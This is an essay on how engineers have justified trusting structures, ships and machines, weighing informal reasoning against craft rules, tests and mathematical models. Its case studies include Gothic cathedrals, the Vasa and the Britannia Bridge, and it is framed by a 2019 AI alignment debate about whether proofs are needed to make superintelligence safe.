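# Empirical and mathematical methods for making complex systems safe, and whether informal reasoning has ever been enough

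## What are the different grounds for trusting a machine?

Safety engineering tries to keep bridges, aircraft, power stations and computer programs from harming the people who depend on them. Its standing difficulty is that people must decide whether to rely on a machine before most of its life has happened. Passengers board an airliner that hasn't yet flown through the worst storm it will meet, and traffic crosses a new bridge that hasn't yet stood through a hundred winters. Somebody therefore has to vouch for how the machine will behave in conditions it hasn't yet faced. People have done so on very different grounds: the machine looked right, their predecessors had built others like it, they had tested it, or they had worked out on paper how it would behave.

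In 2019 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, argued online about how far such grounds can reach. One participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) doubted that there were many complicated systems in which informal reasoning had prevented every failure without support from experiments or mathematics, and concluded that making a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) safe would require a mathematical theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) linked to the discussion in its *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from the same summer, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had less faith than MIRI in anyone's ability to write such proofs. The doubt about informal reasoning is a historical claim, so people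 can check it against the history of bridges and ships without holding a view on AI.

### Four reasons to trust a shelf

A bookshelf is enough to tell the grounds apart. Suppose that it has to hold 50 kg of books.

The owner might look at the board, decide it is sturdy and load it. This is *informal reasoning*, which means argument in words or intuition, with no designed test and no model from which anyone can derive a result. An argument can run to many pages and still be informal. Informal reasoning is usually right about shelves, but it is bad at settling disagreements. If a visitor thinks the board is flimsy, it gives neither of them anything to measure. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, makes this complaint about discussions of AI's future, where loose questions let everybody join in but disagreements then become a clash of intuitions.

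Informal reasoning becomes less reliable as systems become more complex. In *Reasoning About Systems*, Wayne argues that the factors affecting programmers' productivity, such as tools and habits, change one another's effects, so nobody can work out their combined effect by thinking alone. He compares this to the three-body problem in astronomy, which has no general closed-form solution. The comparison is not quite as bleak as he makes it, since astronomers predict the motions of many bodies very well by using a model to compute them step by step. Informal reasoning alone would not be enough to make those predictions.

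A carpenter would have better grounds for trusting the shelf than the owner's glance. She uses boards as thick as her master's and sets the brackets no farther apart than he did, because shelves built that way have stayed up. *Craft experience* means rules like these, which builders hand down and correct as earlier work succeeds or fails, without deriving them from a theory.

Somebody could instead put 100 kg of sandbags on the shelf, leave them overnight and find the shelf intact in the morning. This is the *empirical method*, which covers designed tests, operating records and the trends that people fit to them. From this test, the owner also learns that the shelf's *safety factor*, the ratio of the load it can bear to the load it is expected to bear, was at least two for that night.

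The remaining ground is a *mathematical model*, a set of explicit assumptions about a system from which someone can calculate or prove how it will behave. Suppose the board is 1 m long, 25 cm wide and 2 cm thick, and rests freely on a support at each end. Fifty kilograms of books press down with a force *W* of about 490 newtons. If they are spread evenly along the board, the bending moment (the turning effect that bends it) is greatest in the middle, where it is *WL*/8, or about 61 newton-metres, with *L* the length. The stress at the surface of the wood is then 6*M*/(*bt*²), or about 3.7 megapascals, with *M* the moment, *b* the width and *t* the thickness. Sound pine breaks in bending at some tens of megapascals, so the board should hold several times this load.

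The owner can also use the formula to calculate the stress in a shelf that nobody has built. Suppose he wants a 2 m shelf made from the same board, with the same weight of books per metre. The load and the length both double, so the stress rises fourfold, to nearly 15 megapascals. A carpenter who has only made one-metre shelves might well guess that the stress would double. A conclusion like this about sizes, conditions or systems outside the range that anyone has tested is an *extrapolation*.

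### "Without mathematics" is the weaker claim

The carpenter knows no mechanics, and her shelves stay up. This doesn't show that informal reasoning is enough, because her rule about thickness came from trial and error. Some earlier carpenter used thinner boards, they split, and his apprentices used thicker ones. Nobody designed those trials or wrote them down, but they involved real loads and real breakages.

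So a cathedral or a ship built without calculation would count against the claim that safety needs mathematics, but not against the claim that informal reasoning alone has never been enough. A counterexample to the second claim would need builders who had no earlier failures to learn from, ran no tests along the way, and had no model. The 2019 claim was also about complicated systems and about avoiding *all* failures, so putting up a shelf by intuition would not be evidence against it.

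Experience should count as empirical backing for a design when it concerns things of the same kind and when a failure would have changed the rule. The carpenter's experience with shelves meets that standard, but the owner's general familiarity with wood does not. If merely having watched things fall were enough, no builder's reasoning would be purely informal, and this argument would be true only by definition. Many real cases will fall between the carpenter's and the owner's, and in those the backing is a matter of degree.

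### Where a proof puts the doubt

People often confuse calculation with proof. The figure of 3.7 megapascals is a calculation for one arrangement of books. If the owner instead piles the whole weight at the midpoint, the greatest moment doubles to *WL*/4 and the stress rises to about 7.4 megapascals. There are infinitely many other arrangements, so nobody can calculate the stress for each one.

A proof can cover every arrangement of the books at once. A single book of weight *P*, at a distance *a* from the left end of a board of length *L*, produces its greatest moment directly underneath itself, and that moment is *Pa*(*L* − *a*)/*L*. This is largest when *a* is half of *L*, so the book contributes at most *PL*/4 at any point of the board. The moments from separate books add up, so the total is at most *WL*/4, where *W* is the total weight of the books. Therefore, no arrangement of 50 kg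 can stress the board beyond 7.4 megapascals.

Ten thousand loading tests could not establish that by themselves, since each covers only one arrangement. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* used the same contrast to argue for testing, saying that proofs are far harder to get because a proof has to deal with every possible scenario, while a test of an AI system has to look at only one.

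Someone who has followed the proof about the shelf can doubt its conclusion only by doubting its assumptions. The assumptions are that the books weigh 50 kg in all and nothing else presses on the board, that the board rests on both supports, that its thickness is even, and that wood bends in proportion to its load, as in the theory of beams. To conclude from the stress that the shelf will hold, the owner must also assume that this board has no large knot in a bad place.

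Usually this is a good trade, because the list is short and someone can check it with a scale and a ruler. One contributor to the open thread saw the same advantage for AI, because a formal statement of what "beneficial" means is much smaller than a whole AI design and so easier to search for flaws. But the contributor warned that writing the statement is itself informal work in which people make mistakes.

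Relying on the proof is a mistake when its list of assumptions is incomplete. The argument above leaves out the screws that hold the supports to the wall. If they pull out of the plaster, the shelf will fall even though every line of the proof is correct.

Proofs can also contain plain mistakes. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern observes that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than "proofs" of false ones, and infers that the error rate among proofs may matter less than one would fear. This reassurance does not extend to physical questions, such as whether plaster will hold a screw, because mathematicians' good instincts about which theorems are true do not apply there. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof that a design or program meets its specification, guards against errors in the steps but does not test the assumptions.

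### What a night under sandbags leaves open

Unlike the proof, a loading test of the real object includes the parts that its designer forgot. The sandbags pull on the screws even if nobody thought about the screws.

But the result is evidence about this board holding 100 kg for one night in a dry room, and the owner wants it to hold 50 kg for twenty years. Wood that carries a load for years keeps sagging, and it breaks at a lower load than it would in a test of a few minutes. So the step from one night to twenty years needs other support, perhaps records of old shelves or a model of how wood weakens with time. People briefly overload a thing in the hope that the extra weight makes up for the shorter time. Whether double the weight is enough depends on the wood, and the owner cannot learn that from the sandbags.

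We need separate reasons to trust the shelf when other things change, such as when the summer is damp or a child climbs it. We also need them for a second board from the same shop that looks identical but has a knot on the underside.

### Building it right and building the right thing

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking, and the distinction applies to both tests and mathematics. *Verification* is checking a product against its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. *Validation* is checking whether a product that meets the specification does what people need where they will use it. NASA, the American space agency, describes verification as proof that "the product was done right" and validation as proof that "the right product was done". Its engineers verify a system by collecting objective evidence that it meets every "shall" statement in the requirements,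 and validate it by comparing it with what its users expect of it in its intended environment.

The two-metre shelf shows how a design can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the shelf to hold 100 kg of books without breaking. A sound board can do this, at a stress of 15 megapascals. But for the same load per metre, sag grows with the fourth power of the length. A one-metre pine board of the same width and thickness sags by about 4 mm under 50 kg, while the two-metre board sags by about 6 cm under 100 kg. The books slide towards the middle, and the owner takes the shelf down even though it met the specification. According to *Product Realization*, a set of notes that seems to follow NASA's handbook, many systems complete verification and then fail at some critical phase of validation.

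The mistake here was in the specification, which set no limit on sag, and a sharp reader could have found it before anyone sawed a plank. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a symposium of systems engineers, therefore apply both checks to the requirements as well as to the product. They ask whether the requirements are correct and complete, and then whether they represent what the customer needs. For the product, they want objective evidence that it meets the requirements, and then a trial by typical operators in a typical environment. NASA's handbook for software engineers also covers checking the requirements, and it extends the check to abnormal conditions, which would include the climbing child.

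Models need validation as much as specifications do. According to beam theory, the one-metre board should sag about 2 mm under 25 kg. If the owner puts 25 kg on it and measures 5 mm, at least one assumption is false. He still has to find out which one, but he has learned of the problem before trusting the shelf with anything heavier.

All of this still involves informal reasoning. NASA leaves the choice of verification or validation method to engineering judgment, and the owner could not have used a formula to decide that the screws deserved a test and earthquakes did not. Nobody in the dispute thinks engineers can do without such judgment, but they disagree about how far engineers can rely on it alone.

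### Three questions for the historical cases

A structure that has stood for centuries does not wear its grounds on its face, and its builders may well have relied on several at once. Three questions help to pull them apart:

1. What predicted, before anyone depended on it, that the system would be safe?
2. What caught the errors?
3. What justified going beyond what people had already tried?

The carpenter used her rule to make the prediction for the one-metre shelf, and loading it with sandbags would have revealed a bad board. The third question hardly arises for that shelf, because she had made dozens like it, but it is the question that matters for the two-metre shelf. If she built the longer shelf because the shorter ones had held, she extrapolated from a resemblance, and if it stays up, it may only have been stronger than it needed to be. If she used the formula, she relied on assumptions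 that she could have tested at one metre. The finished shelf looks the same in both cases, so to tell which she did, a historian has to find out what she knew before she put any books on it.

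## Did builders ever make great structures safe without calculation?

Gothic cathedrals are the strongest candidates for great structures made safe without calculation. In the thirteenth century, French masons raised stone vaults more than 40 m above the floor. Galileo did not publish his work on the strength of beams until 1638, and engineers did not apply a scientific theory of structures to buildings until the nineteenth century. Many of the vaults still stand, so it matters what the masons used instead of a scientific theory.

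### Design by proportion

Builders used rules of proportion. A mason following one late Gothic manual, *Vom des Chores Mass* (roughly, "on the measure of the choir"), made the choir wall a tenth of the choir's span thick and each buttress, the masonry that props the wall from outside, three tenths of the span deep. He then derived the sizes of the vault ribs and window bars from the wall thickness by drawing squares inside squares. A 10 m choir gets a 1 m wall and 3 m buttresses, and a 15 m choir gets 1.5 m and 4.5 m. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes many such rules and notes that builders considered them correct for a building of any size.

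Such rules are much older than the cathedrals. In *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, the Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman finds part of a builder's manual from about 600 BC in the biblical book of Ezekiel. Vitruvius, a Roman architect writing around 30 BC, repeated the rules, and copies of his books contributed to the secrets of the medieval masons' lodges. Some of those secrets survive in the thirteenth-century sketchbook of Villard de Honnecourt, who drew the rotated squares. A mason learned the rules as he rose from apprentice to journeyman to master, and the best masters then studied in a design office before they took charge of a major building.

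The reasons behind the rules were not passed on as reliably as the rules themselves. At Milan, masters argued at length about how to proceed with the cathedral, including whether to base its proportions on a triangle or a square. In *Some Historical Notes* (2025), Heyman takes the dispute as a sign that the old rules persisted while the intuitive justifications for them were being lost. A rule can keep working after people forget why it works, but they then can't tell under what conditions it will fail.

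### Why the rules worked

Heyman supplied a reason in 1966, when most of the buildings were already several centuries old. He assumed three things about masonry:

- It has no strength in tension, so the stones come apart if anything pulls on them.
- It has unlimited strength in compression, so the stones never crush.
- The stones never slide over one another.

These assumptions, Heyman writes in *Some Structural Elements* (2014), "effectively eliminated material properties from the discussion". Under them, whether the structure stands depends only on its shape.

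The shape of an arch determines whether it stands. Half an arch standing alone would topple inwards, but in a whole arch the other half holds it up by pushing horizontally against it at the top. Each stone on the way down adds its weight to that push, so the combined force points more steeply towards the ground at each joint. The path of this force from joint to joint is called the *line of thrust*. Robert Hooke saw in 1675 that this path has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, because a chain can only pull and an arch can only push. Where the line touches the edge of the masonry, the joint opens like a hinge, and an arch with enough hinges collapses.

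Many lines of thrust may fit inside a thick arch, and nobody can say which is the real one. In *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* (2018), Heyman compares the problem to a four-legged café table. If one leg is a fraction of a millimetre clear of the pavement, it carries nothing, and a small shift of the table moves the gap to another leg. A calculation that assumes a perfect floor therefore gives the wrong forces. Engineers don't need to know the real forces, because the *safe theorem* guarantees that the structure will not collapse under given loads if they can find one line of thrust that balances those loads and stays inside the masonry everywhere. Engineers proved the theorem for steel frames in the mid-twentieth century, as part of a theory of collapse called limit analysis, and Heyman applied it to masonry.

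For example, a semicircular arch carrying only its own weight must have a thickness of at least about a tenth of its radius, or roughly 1/18 of its span. No line of thrust fits inside a thinner arch. An arch twice as thick as the minimum has what Heyman calls a geometrical factor of safety of two.

These figures are all proportions, not lengths in metres. If a mason doubles every dimension of an arch, each stone weighs eight times as much, so every force in the arch grows eightfold. The directions of the forces stay the same, and the line of thrust takes the same path through the larger stones. A rule of proportion can therefore be scaled up. For the same reason, as Huerta points out in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, a small model made of blocks is a fair guide to a large vault. Small models are less reliable guides to most other structures.

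Doubling every dimension of a stone structure doubles the stress from its own weight, because eight times the force acts on four times the area. But the stress starts very low. A plain pier 48 m high, the height of the tallest Gothic vault, built in stone weighing 25 kN per cubic metre, has a stress at its base of 25 × 48 = 1,200 kN per square metre, or 1.2 megapascals. If the stone crushes at about 40 megapascals, the pier would have to be 1,600 m high before its own weight crushed it. Real piers are under more stress because they also carry vaults, roofs and wind. Even so, Heyman puts the average stress in the piers under a cathedral tower at less than a tenth of the crushing strength, and in flying buttresses (the sloping arches that prop a high vault from outside) at around a hundredth.

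A builder who calculated only the stress could have done worse than one who followed the rules. Huerta gives the example of a sandstone arch with an 18 m span, which must be at least about 1 m thick to stand. If it is only 80 mm thicker than that, the stress is a fifth of the crushing strength, so the arch looks safe on a strength calculation even though it is close to folding up. The usual geometrical safety factor of two would make it about 2 m thick.

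### Galileo's beams

Galileo thought proportional design was a mistake. He argued that if a structure grows while keeping the same shape and material, its weight increases with the cube of its size, but the cross-sectional area that carries the weight increases only with the square. Large structures are therefore weaker relative to their weight than small ones, and at some size they must break under their own weight. He applied this conclusion to ships, palaces and temples.

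The conclusion is right for a beam, which reaches its limit at a much smaller size than a pier does. Suppose a stone lintel is 5 m long and half a metre deep. The formula used for the shelf gives a bending stress of about 0.94 megapascals under the lintel's own weight. The underside is in tension, which stone resists poorly. If the stone breaks in bending at 4 megapascals, a mason can scale up the lintel a little over four times, to a length of about 21 m, before it breaks, while he could scale up the 48 m pier 33 times.

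Huerta concedes that Galileo's law applies to the pier too, but says the error was to suppose that stress is what limits a stone building. For a semicircular sandstone arch of twice the minimum thickness, he puts the largest span at 128 m with a cautious working stress and 640 m at the full crushing strength. The masons did not know where this limit lay, but they never came near it. The bridge at Trezzo in northern Italy, built in the 1370s, spanned 72 m, and nobody exceeded that until after 1900.

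### Beauvais

Beauvais Cathedral, north of Paris, is the famous failure. Its builders began the choir in 1225 and took the vaults to 48 m, compared with 42 m at Amiens. Part of the vaulting fell on 29 November 1284, after standing for about twelve years.

Rodríguez Elizalde (2025), in *Beauvais Cathedral*, surveys a century and a half of explanations for the collapse and finds no consensus. Viollet-le-Duc, the nineteenth-century restorer, blamed the failure of some slender stone shafts between the flying buttresses. Others have blamed piers set too far apart, and Benouville blamed poor workmanship on a sound design. Frankl suspected the foundations, though there is little evidence of uneven settlement. Heyman calculated that the structure was stable as a whole and concluded that something small and local had set off the collapse. Wolfe and Mark, who tested a scale model, thought that changing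 winds had cracked a pier. Como proposes that the mortar crept, deforming slowly under a steady load, until the slender piers bowed sideways and buckled.

These explanations differ in whether they count against scaling by proportion. Height alone seems unlikely to explain the collapse, because an exact enlargement of Amiens to 48 m would raise the stress by only 14 per cent. A larger building of the same shape is also no more at risk from a given wind, since the force of the wind grows with the square of the building's size and the weight that holds it down grows with the cube. If wide spacing or slender piers brought the vaults down, the masons had departed from proven proportions, and the collapse is not evidence against the rules.

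Como's explanation is harder to reconcile with the rules. The stress at which a pier buckles depends on its slenderness and stiffness. Scaling up the pier does not raise that limit, but it does raise the actual stress. Foundations have roughly the same problem, because the pressure on the ground also rises with size and soil is far weaker than stone. A building can therefore fail because it is too big, even if its line of thrust is perfectly placed.

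Heyman's three assumptions leave out some causes of failure. Boothby and Coronelli (2024), in *The Stone Skeleton*, a reappraisal of his 1966 article of that name, still recommend his method for first estimates, but they warn that it can overestimate a structure's strength because of factors such as creep, settling foundations and crushing at the hinges. They also show stones that have slid in the arches of Milan Cathedral, although Heyman's third assumption is that stones don't slide. According to *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures*, assemblies of blocks can collapse by sliding even when the forces on them can balance. Heyman's account explains why most of the builders' proportions worked, but it doesn't guarantee that every building that followed them was safe.

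After the collapse, the builders at Beauvais doubled the number of piers, and the choir has stood since, with the help of iron ties. In 1569 their successors began a tower more than 150 m high over the crossing, although there was still no nave to steady it on the west. The tower fell on Ascension Day 1573.

### Counting only the survivors

Huerta argues that because the masterpieces of the past have lasted for centuries, it isn't reasonable to believe that their builders followed an incorrect approach. But the buildings that visitors see today are the ones that survived. Suppose that masons put up 200 high vaults by some rule and 60 fell within a generation. People would have cleared the rubble and built something else on those sites, so today's visitors would see 140 standing vaults and no sign that the rule had failed nearly a third of the time.

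This is *survivorship bias*, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the cathedrals still standing. Historians would need a list of every vault that masons began, including those in small churches whose collapse nobody recorded. Beauvais is a well-known failure partly because so much of it survived. Repairs make the early builders look even more successful, because a vault held up by ties added in a later century looks from the floor like one that its first builder got right.

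Survivorship bias weakens Heyman's argument much less, because the argument does not depend on counting surviving buildings. The line of thrust would scale with the arch even if only one cathedral were left. But we can't infer from the survivors how often the masons misjudged things that the geometry leaves out, such as the soil, the mortar and the order of construction.

### A test that somebody stopped

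Shipwrights also worked by proportion, and the Swedish warship *Vasa* shows what could happen when they changed the proportions. She left Stockholm on her maiden voyage on 10 August 1628 with 64 bronze guns and sank about twenty minutes later, less than a mile out. Thirty people died, according to GBH's *New clues emerge in centuries old Swedish shipwreck* (2016). The Vasa Museum describes how a gust tipped the ship and she slowly recovered, before a stronger one tipped her far enough for water to pour in through the open gunports of the lower deck.

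When a ship leans, its hull displaces more water on the low side, so the upward force of the water moves to that side. For small angles, this force acts through a nearly fixed point on the ship's centreline, the metacentre, and the ship rights itself only if its centre of gravity is below that point. Every heavy gun on an upper deck raises the centre of gravity and brings it closer to the metacentre. King Gustav II Adolf had insisted on 24-pounders for both gun decks, according to The Past's *Back to the Drawing Board*, whereas later ships kept their heaviest guns on the lowest gun deck.

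Henrik Hybertsson, who designed *Vasa*, had little experience of ships with two gun decks, and, according to Military History Matters' *Back to the drawing board*, shipbuilders of the time did not use technical drawings. An exact enlargement of a stable ship is steadier than the original in the same wind, because the overturning effect of the wind grows with the cube of the ship's size and the righting effect with the fourth power. But *Vasa* was not an exact enlargement of an earlier ship. She carried more weight high up, with too little hull below the waterline to balance it, so the old proportions were no evidence that she would be stable.

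A test before the voyage did show that *Vasa* was unstable. Captain Söfring Hansson had thirty men run back and forth across the deck to make the ship roll, while Vice Admiral Klas Fleming watched. Fleming stopped them after three runs because the ship would have capsized at the quay if they had continued. He still ordered it to sea, under heavy pressure from the king. The ship's master revealed the test at the inquest, but the Vasa Museum reports in *The inquiry* that nobody ever questioned Fleming, who is supposed to have said, "If only His Majesty were home!" The museum also says in *Blame game* that *Vasa* would not have sunk if the captain had sailed with the gunports closed.

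*Vasa* is poor evidence that people in 1628 needed a theory of stability to avoid the disaster, because thirty men exposed the fault in a few minutes. The advantage of a calculation is that somebody could have done it before the hull existed, when the guns' positions were still easy to change. In 1629 the same yard finished a sister ship, *Äpplet*, with different proportions. She stayed afloat until 1658, when the navy deliberately sank her to block a channel.

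### Was it informal reasoning?

The best evidence that they did is the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, where the columns of the nave are so slender that they hardly look able to resist the sideways push of the aisle vaults. The unknown master piled pyramids of stone and heavy walls on top of the high arches, out of sight from the floor. The extra weight presses down through the columns, so that the combined force on them tilts only slightly from vertical. It also makes the high vault push outwards harder, so he made the outer buttresses 8 m deep for a nave spanning 20 m, well above the usual Gothic proportion of a quarter of the span. In 1912 the architect Rubió i Bellver drew the forces to scale and confirmed that the arrangement balances. The master understood something about how weight steadies stone, and was not just copying dimensions from a manual.

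But he did have precedents. Gothic masons routinely put heavy keystones on pointed arches for the same purpose, and the builders of a thirteenth-century bridge at Martorell, in Catalonia, had put a small tower on the crown of its arch. Huerta traces arches back some 6,000 years, to small ones over tombs, and describes about 2,000 years of structural experiment before they became part of architecture above ground. Heyman says that builders found the correct shapes by trial and error. Every new arch was also tested when the carpenters removed the timber frame that had held up the stones. The arch then carried its whole weight for the first time, which in a stone vault is most of the load it will ever carry. This test would expose a badly shaped arch at once, but it could not reveal slow creep or the effect of a storm years later.

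The masons worked without mathematics, but they supplemented informal reasoning with rules based on a long record of arches that had stood or fallen. These rules did not prevent every failure.

The record of past structures gave builders no reason to trust their rules beyond it. A mason who scaled up an arch by proportion and a carpenter who scaled up a floor beam the same way had the same kind of evidence: smaller ones had held. Scaling by proportion works for arches but not for floor beams, and neither builder could have learned this from his rule.

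## When does a test on a small model predict the full-size thing?

Engineers can trust a small test when they have a *similarity law*, a rule for which quantities must match for the test to represent the full-size case. Masons had such a law for arches without knowing it. In 1845 the railway engineer Robert Stephenson needed one for iron beams, because he wanted to run trains through a wrought-iron tube spanning 450 feet (137 m), far longer than any yet built.

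### Fairbairn's tubes

The Britannia Bridge was to cross the Menai Straits, between the Welsh mainland and Anglesey. The Admiralty refused to allow arches because it thought they would obstruct shipping. Suspension bridges were also unsuitable for trains. Stephenson had already had to replace one on the Stockton and Darlington Railway because its roadway heaved in waves as soon as trains used it. So he asked William Fairbairn, who had an ironworks at Millwall in London, to find out by experiment whether a tube would work. Pole writes in *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* that no one had yet drawn the tube or calculated its strength.

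Fairbairn hung weights from the middle of round, oval and rectangular riveted tubes up to about 30 feet long. Many of them failed at the top, where the thin plates wrinkled. Engineers put most of the metal in a cast-iron beam at the bottom, because cast iron is weak in tension. One rectangular tube with its thinner plate on top gave way at 3,788 pounds. When Fairbairn turned it upside down, it carried 7,148 pounds.

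This wrinkling is *buckling*, in which a thin plate under compression bends sideways well before the metal crushes. Fairbairn brought in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson to find formulas for scaling the results up to full size. Hodgkinson could use the beam theory of the day to calculate the stress at which each tube had failed, but he could not predict that stress for a new tube because the theory left out buckling.

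So he had new tubes made, varying the thickness of the plates and then the size of the whole tube. The resident engineer on the bridge, Edwin Clark, in *The Britannia and Conway Tubular Bridges*, printed the results. These are the stresses at failure, in tons per square inch:

| Depth of tube | Plates roughly 1/47 of the depth | Plates roughly 1/93 of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 inches | 19.2 | 14.5 |
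| 6 inches | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 inches | 24.6 | 13.4 |

A third 24-inch tube, with plates only an eighth of an inch thick, failed at 7.7 tons. An estimate based on the iron's strength in the thickest of the large tubes would have been two and a half times the actual figure.

Hodgkinson concluded that the stress at failure depended on the ratio of plate thickness to tube depth. He could not calculate the stress from that ratio, and wrote that only experiment could supply it. But he now knew to keep the ratio the same when he changed the size. The law was rough. Among the thicker-plated tubes, the smallest was 28 per cent stronger than the largest, so a designer who relied on the smallest would have overestimated the strength of the largest.

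In February 1846 Stephenson reported an estimate from Hodgkinson's formula that a full-size tube with inch-thick plates would carry about 747 tons at its centre in addition to its own weight. He thought this margin too small. Fairbairn and Hodgkinson had seen the same tests but disagreed about how a tube fifteen times as long would behave. Fairbairn believed it could be made strong enough to stand alone, while Hodgkinson recommended adding suspension chains.

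### The one-sixth model

To settle it, Stephenson had Fairbairn build a model with a 75-foot span, a sixth of the planned size in every dimension. Between July 1846 and April 1847 the engineers broke it six times, repairing it and strengthening the failed part between tests. In the first test, the bottom tore at 35.5 tons. They thickened the bottom, and the sides buckled at 43.3 tons. They riveted upright iron stiffeners to the sides, and the bottom tore again at 56.3 tons. In the sixth test, the model carried 86.1 tons before the top crushed. The model originally weighed a little over five tons, and the changes added about one ton of iron.

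The sides had given hardly any trouble in the smaller tubes. Clark says the engineers' early confidence in them proved unfounded, as did their fears about the top, and he warns against drawing careless conclusions about large structures from models. In one of the finished Britannia tubes, stiffening made up more than a third of the weight of the sides.

Clark used the formula *W* = *Cad*/*l* to calculate the tube's strength at other sizes from the model's. Here *W* is the load at the middle that breaks the tube, *a* is the cross-sectional area of the iron, *d* is the depth and *l* is the span. The constant *C* came from breaking the model. If every dimension grows sixfold, *a* grows 36-fold and *d*/*l* stays the same, so the strength grows 36-fold. The weight grows 6³-fold, or 216-fold.

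The final model weighed 6.25 tons and failed under a load of 86.1 tons at the centre. A spread load counts for half at the middle, as it did on the shelf, so half the model's weight brings the total to 89.2 tons. An exact enlargement, six times as large in every dimension, would fail at 36 × 89.2, or about 3,210 tons. It would weigh 1,350 tons, and half of that is 675, which leaves about 2,535 tons for a load at the centre. A builder who assumed that the load grows in proportion to the tube's weight would have expected 18,600 tons, more than seven times as much.

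As Galileo argued, a tube of any given shape can only be so large before it collapses under its own weight. In *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*, Fairbairn put the limit at close to 1,700 feet, though critics had said that a 460-foot tube would collapse.

All of this assumes that the tube keeps its shape and fails by crushing or tearing. Clark states this condition, and the engineers had learned from the model how to meet it. They still had no complete theory of the stresses inside a beam. Clark thought that "the mathematician alone is at a loss", because the problem had almost defied solution but it was easy to compare one beam with another of the same shape and material.

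In January 1848 the engineers tested the first finished tube, built for a sister bridge at Conway, by supporting it at its ends and loading it before they lifted it into place. The 2010 review *Conway and Britannia tubular bridges* counts this as the last in the sequence of tests. Fairbairn wrote that the tube had fully confirmed the model. He was not a neutral judge, but trains began to run through the tube that April and the engineers never installed the chains. The Britannia Bridge opened in 1850.

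The weights showed how the tube would behave under a heavy train, but not in a storm. To test the effect of wind, the engineers laid the model on its side and loaded it with 12 tons. They also watched the Conway tube in a gale, and it moved by no more than an inch. A steady sideways load doesn't imitate gusts on a light, flexible deck well, so engineers later tested models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

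### Froude's ships

Shipbuilders had long towed models without knowing what the results meant for a full-size ship. John Scott Russell made the most ambitious attempt, building and testing more than 100 hulls, from 3-foot models to 200-foot ships. He was looking for the waterline that would make the smallest waves. Physics Today's *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line* describes how his theory misled designers. So testing at many sizes does not by itself produce a similarity law.

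William Froude made models of two hull shapes, *Swan* and *Raven*, in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet, and worked out his scaling law for ships by comparing the three sizes, according to the Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models*. Wind and waves spoiled his outdoor measurements, so he built an 85 m indoor tank at his home in Torquay. The Admiralty paid £2,000 for it but left him to cover any overrun, according to the Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *William Froude, the Father of Hydrodynamics*.

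Froude separated two kinds of resistance, which grow at different rates. A ship uses some of its power to push up waves and some to drag water along its hull.

Waves are the part that a model can reproduce. In deep water, a wave that keeps up with a ship has length 2π*V*²/*g*, where *V* is the ship's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 knots this is about 68 m, or about two thirds of the length of a 100 m ship. For a 4 m model to have the same wave pattern, its waves must be 2.7 m long, which happens at 4 knots. In general, the model and the ship must have the same ratio of speed to the square root of length. Water pressure then grows with the square of the speed, and so in proportion to the length. It acts on an area that grows with the square of the length, so wave resistance grows with the cube of the length.

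Here is the whole method for that ship and its 1/25-scale model, with made-up but realistic forces:

1. Set the model's speed at 20/√25, or 4 knots.
2. Tow the model and measure its total resistance, say 30 newtons.
3. Subtract the friction on its skin, calculated from separate tests on flat planks. If this is 20 newtons, 10 are left for the waves.
4. Multiply the 10 newtons by 25³, or 15,625. The ship's wave resistance is about 156 kilonewtons.
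5. Calculate the friction on the full-size hull at 20 knots, say 160 kilonewtons, and add it. The total is about 316 kilonewtons.

Multiplying the model's whole resistance by 15,625 would have given 469 kilonewtons, which is nearly 50% too high, because the friction in this example grows by a factor of only 8,000.

The Admiralty let Froude check the method by towing a real warship, HMS *Greyhound*. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* treats the agreement as conclusive. Mecaflux's *Froude number and wave ship resistance*, a page from an engineering-software firm, gives the prediction as about 10 per cent below the resistance he measured. An error of that size could easily come from misjudging how rough the hull was. In Froude's plank tests, a 50-foot surface covered in calico had nearly twice the friction of a varnished one.

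The results for *Greyhound* are an independent test of Froude's law only if he derived the law without them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Brief Description Functions and Operation Experimental Model Basin* (1907) says that he deduced it from the results for *Greyhound* and for models together. In the Science Museum's account, he got it from *Swan* and *Raven*, which would make *Greyhound* a real test of the law's predictions. The museum's account seems more likely, since he needed some such law before a tank was worth building.

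### What the units alone can settle

Froude and Hodgkinson each found a combination of quantities to hold constant. In 1914 the physicist Edgar Buckingham published a general way to look for such combinations, now called the Buckingham pi theorem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem* traces the method to Lord Rayleigh in 1877 and notes that Vaschy and Riabouchinsky had published the theorem before Buckingham.

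A physical law can't depend on whether people measure in feet or metres, so we can write it using only combinations of quantities in which the units cancel. If the law relates *n* quantities that involve *k* independent units, there are *n* − *k* such combinations.

Hanche-Olsen (2004) uses a pendulum as an example. The time of one swing might depend on the pendulum's length *l*, gravity *g* and the angle of the swing. These four quantities, including the time itself, involve two units, length and time, so they form two independent combinations without units, which are the angle and the time divided by √(*l*/*g*). The time of a swing must then be √(*l*/*g*) multiplied by a number that depends only on the angle.

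You can't get that number from the units. But somebody who times a 1 m pendulum swinging through 40 degrees has measured it, and can predict that a 100 m pendulum swinging through the same angle will take ten times as long. They don't need to know the equation of motion, but they do need to know that nothing else affects the time. If the pendulum is a feather on a thread, air drag matters a great deal, and you can't tell from the algebra that it was left out.

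For a ship, the relevant quantities are resistance, speed, length, gravity, and the density and viscosity of the water. These six quantities, measured in three basic units, give three independent combinations without units. One is a unitless form of the resistance. The others are the *Froude number*, which is speed divided by the square root of gravity times length, and the *Reynolds number*, which is speed times length times density, divided by viscosity. If the Froude and Reynolds numbers both match, the ship's resistance can be calculated exactly from the model's.

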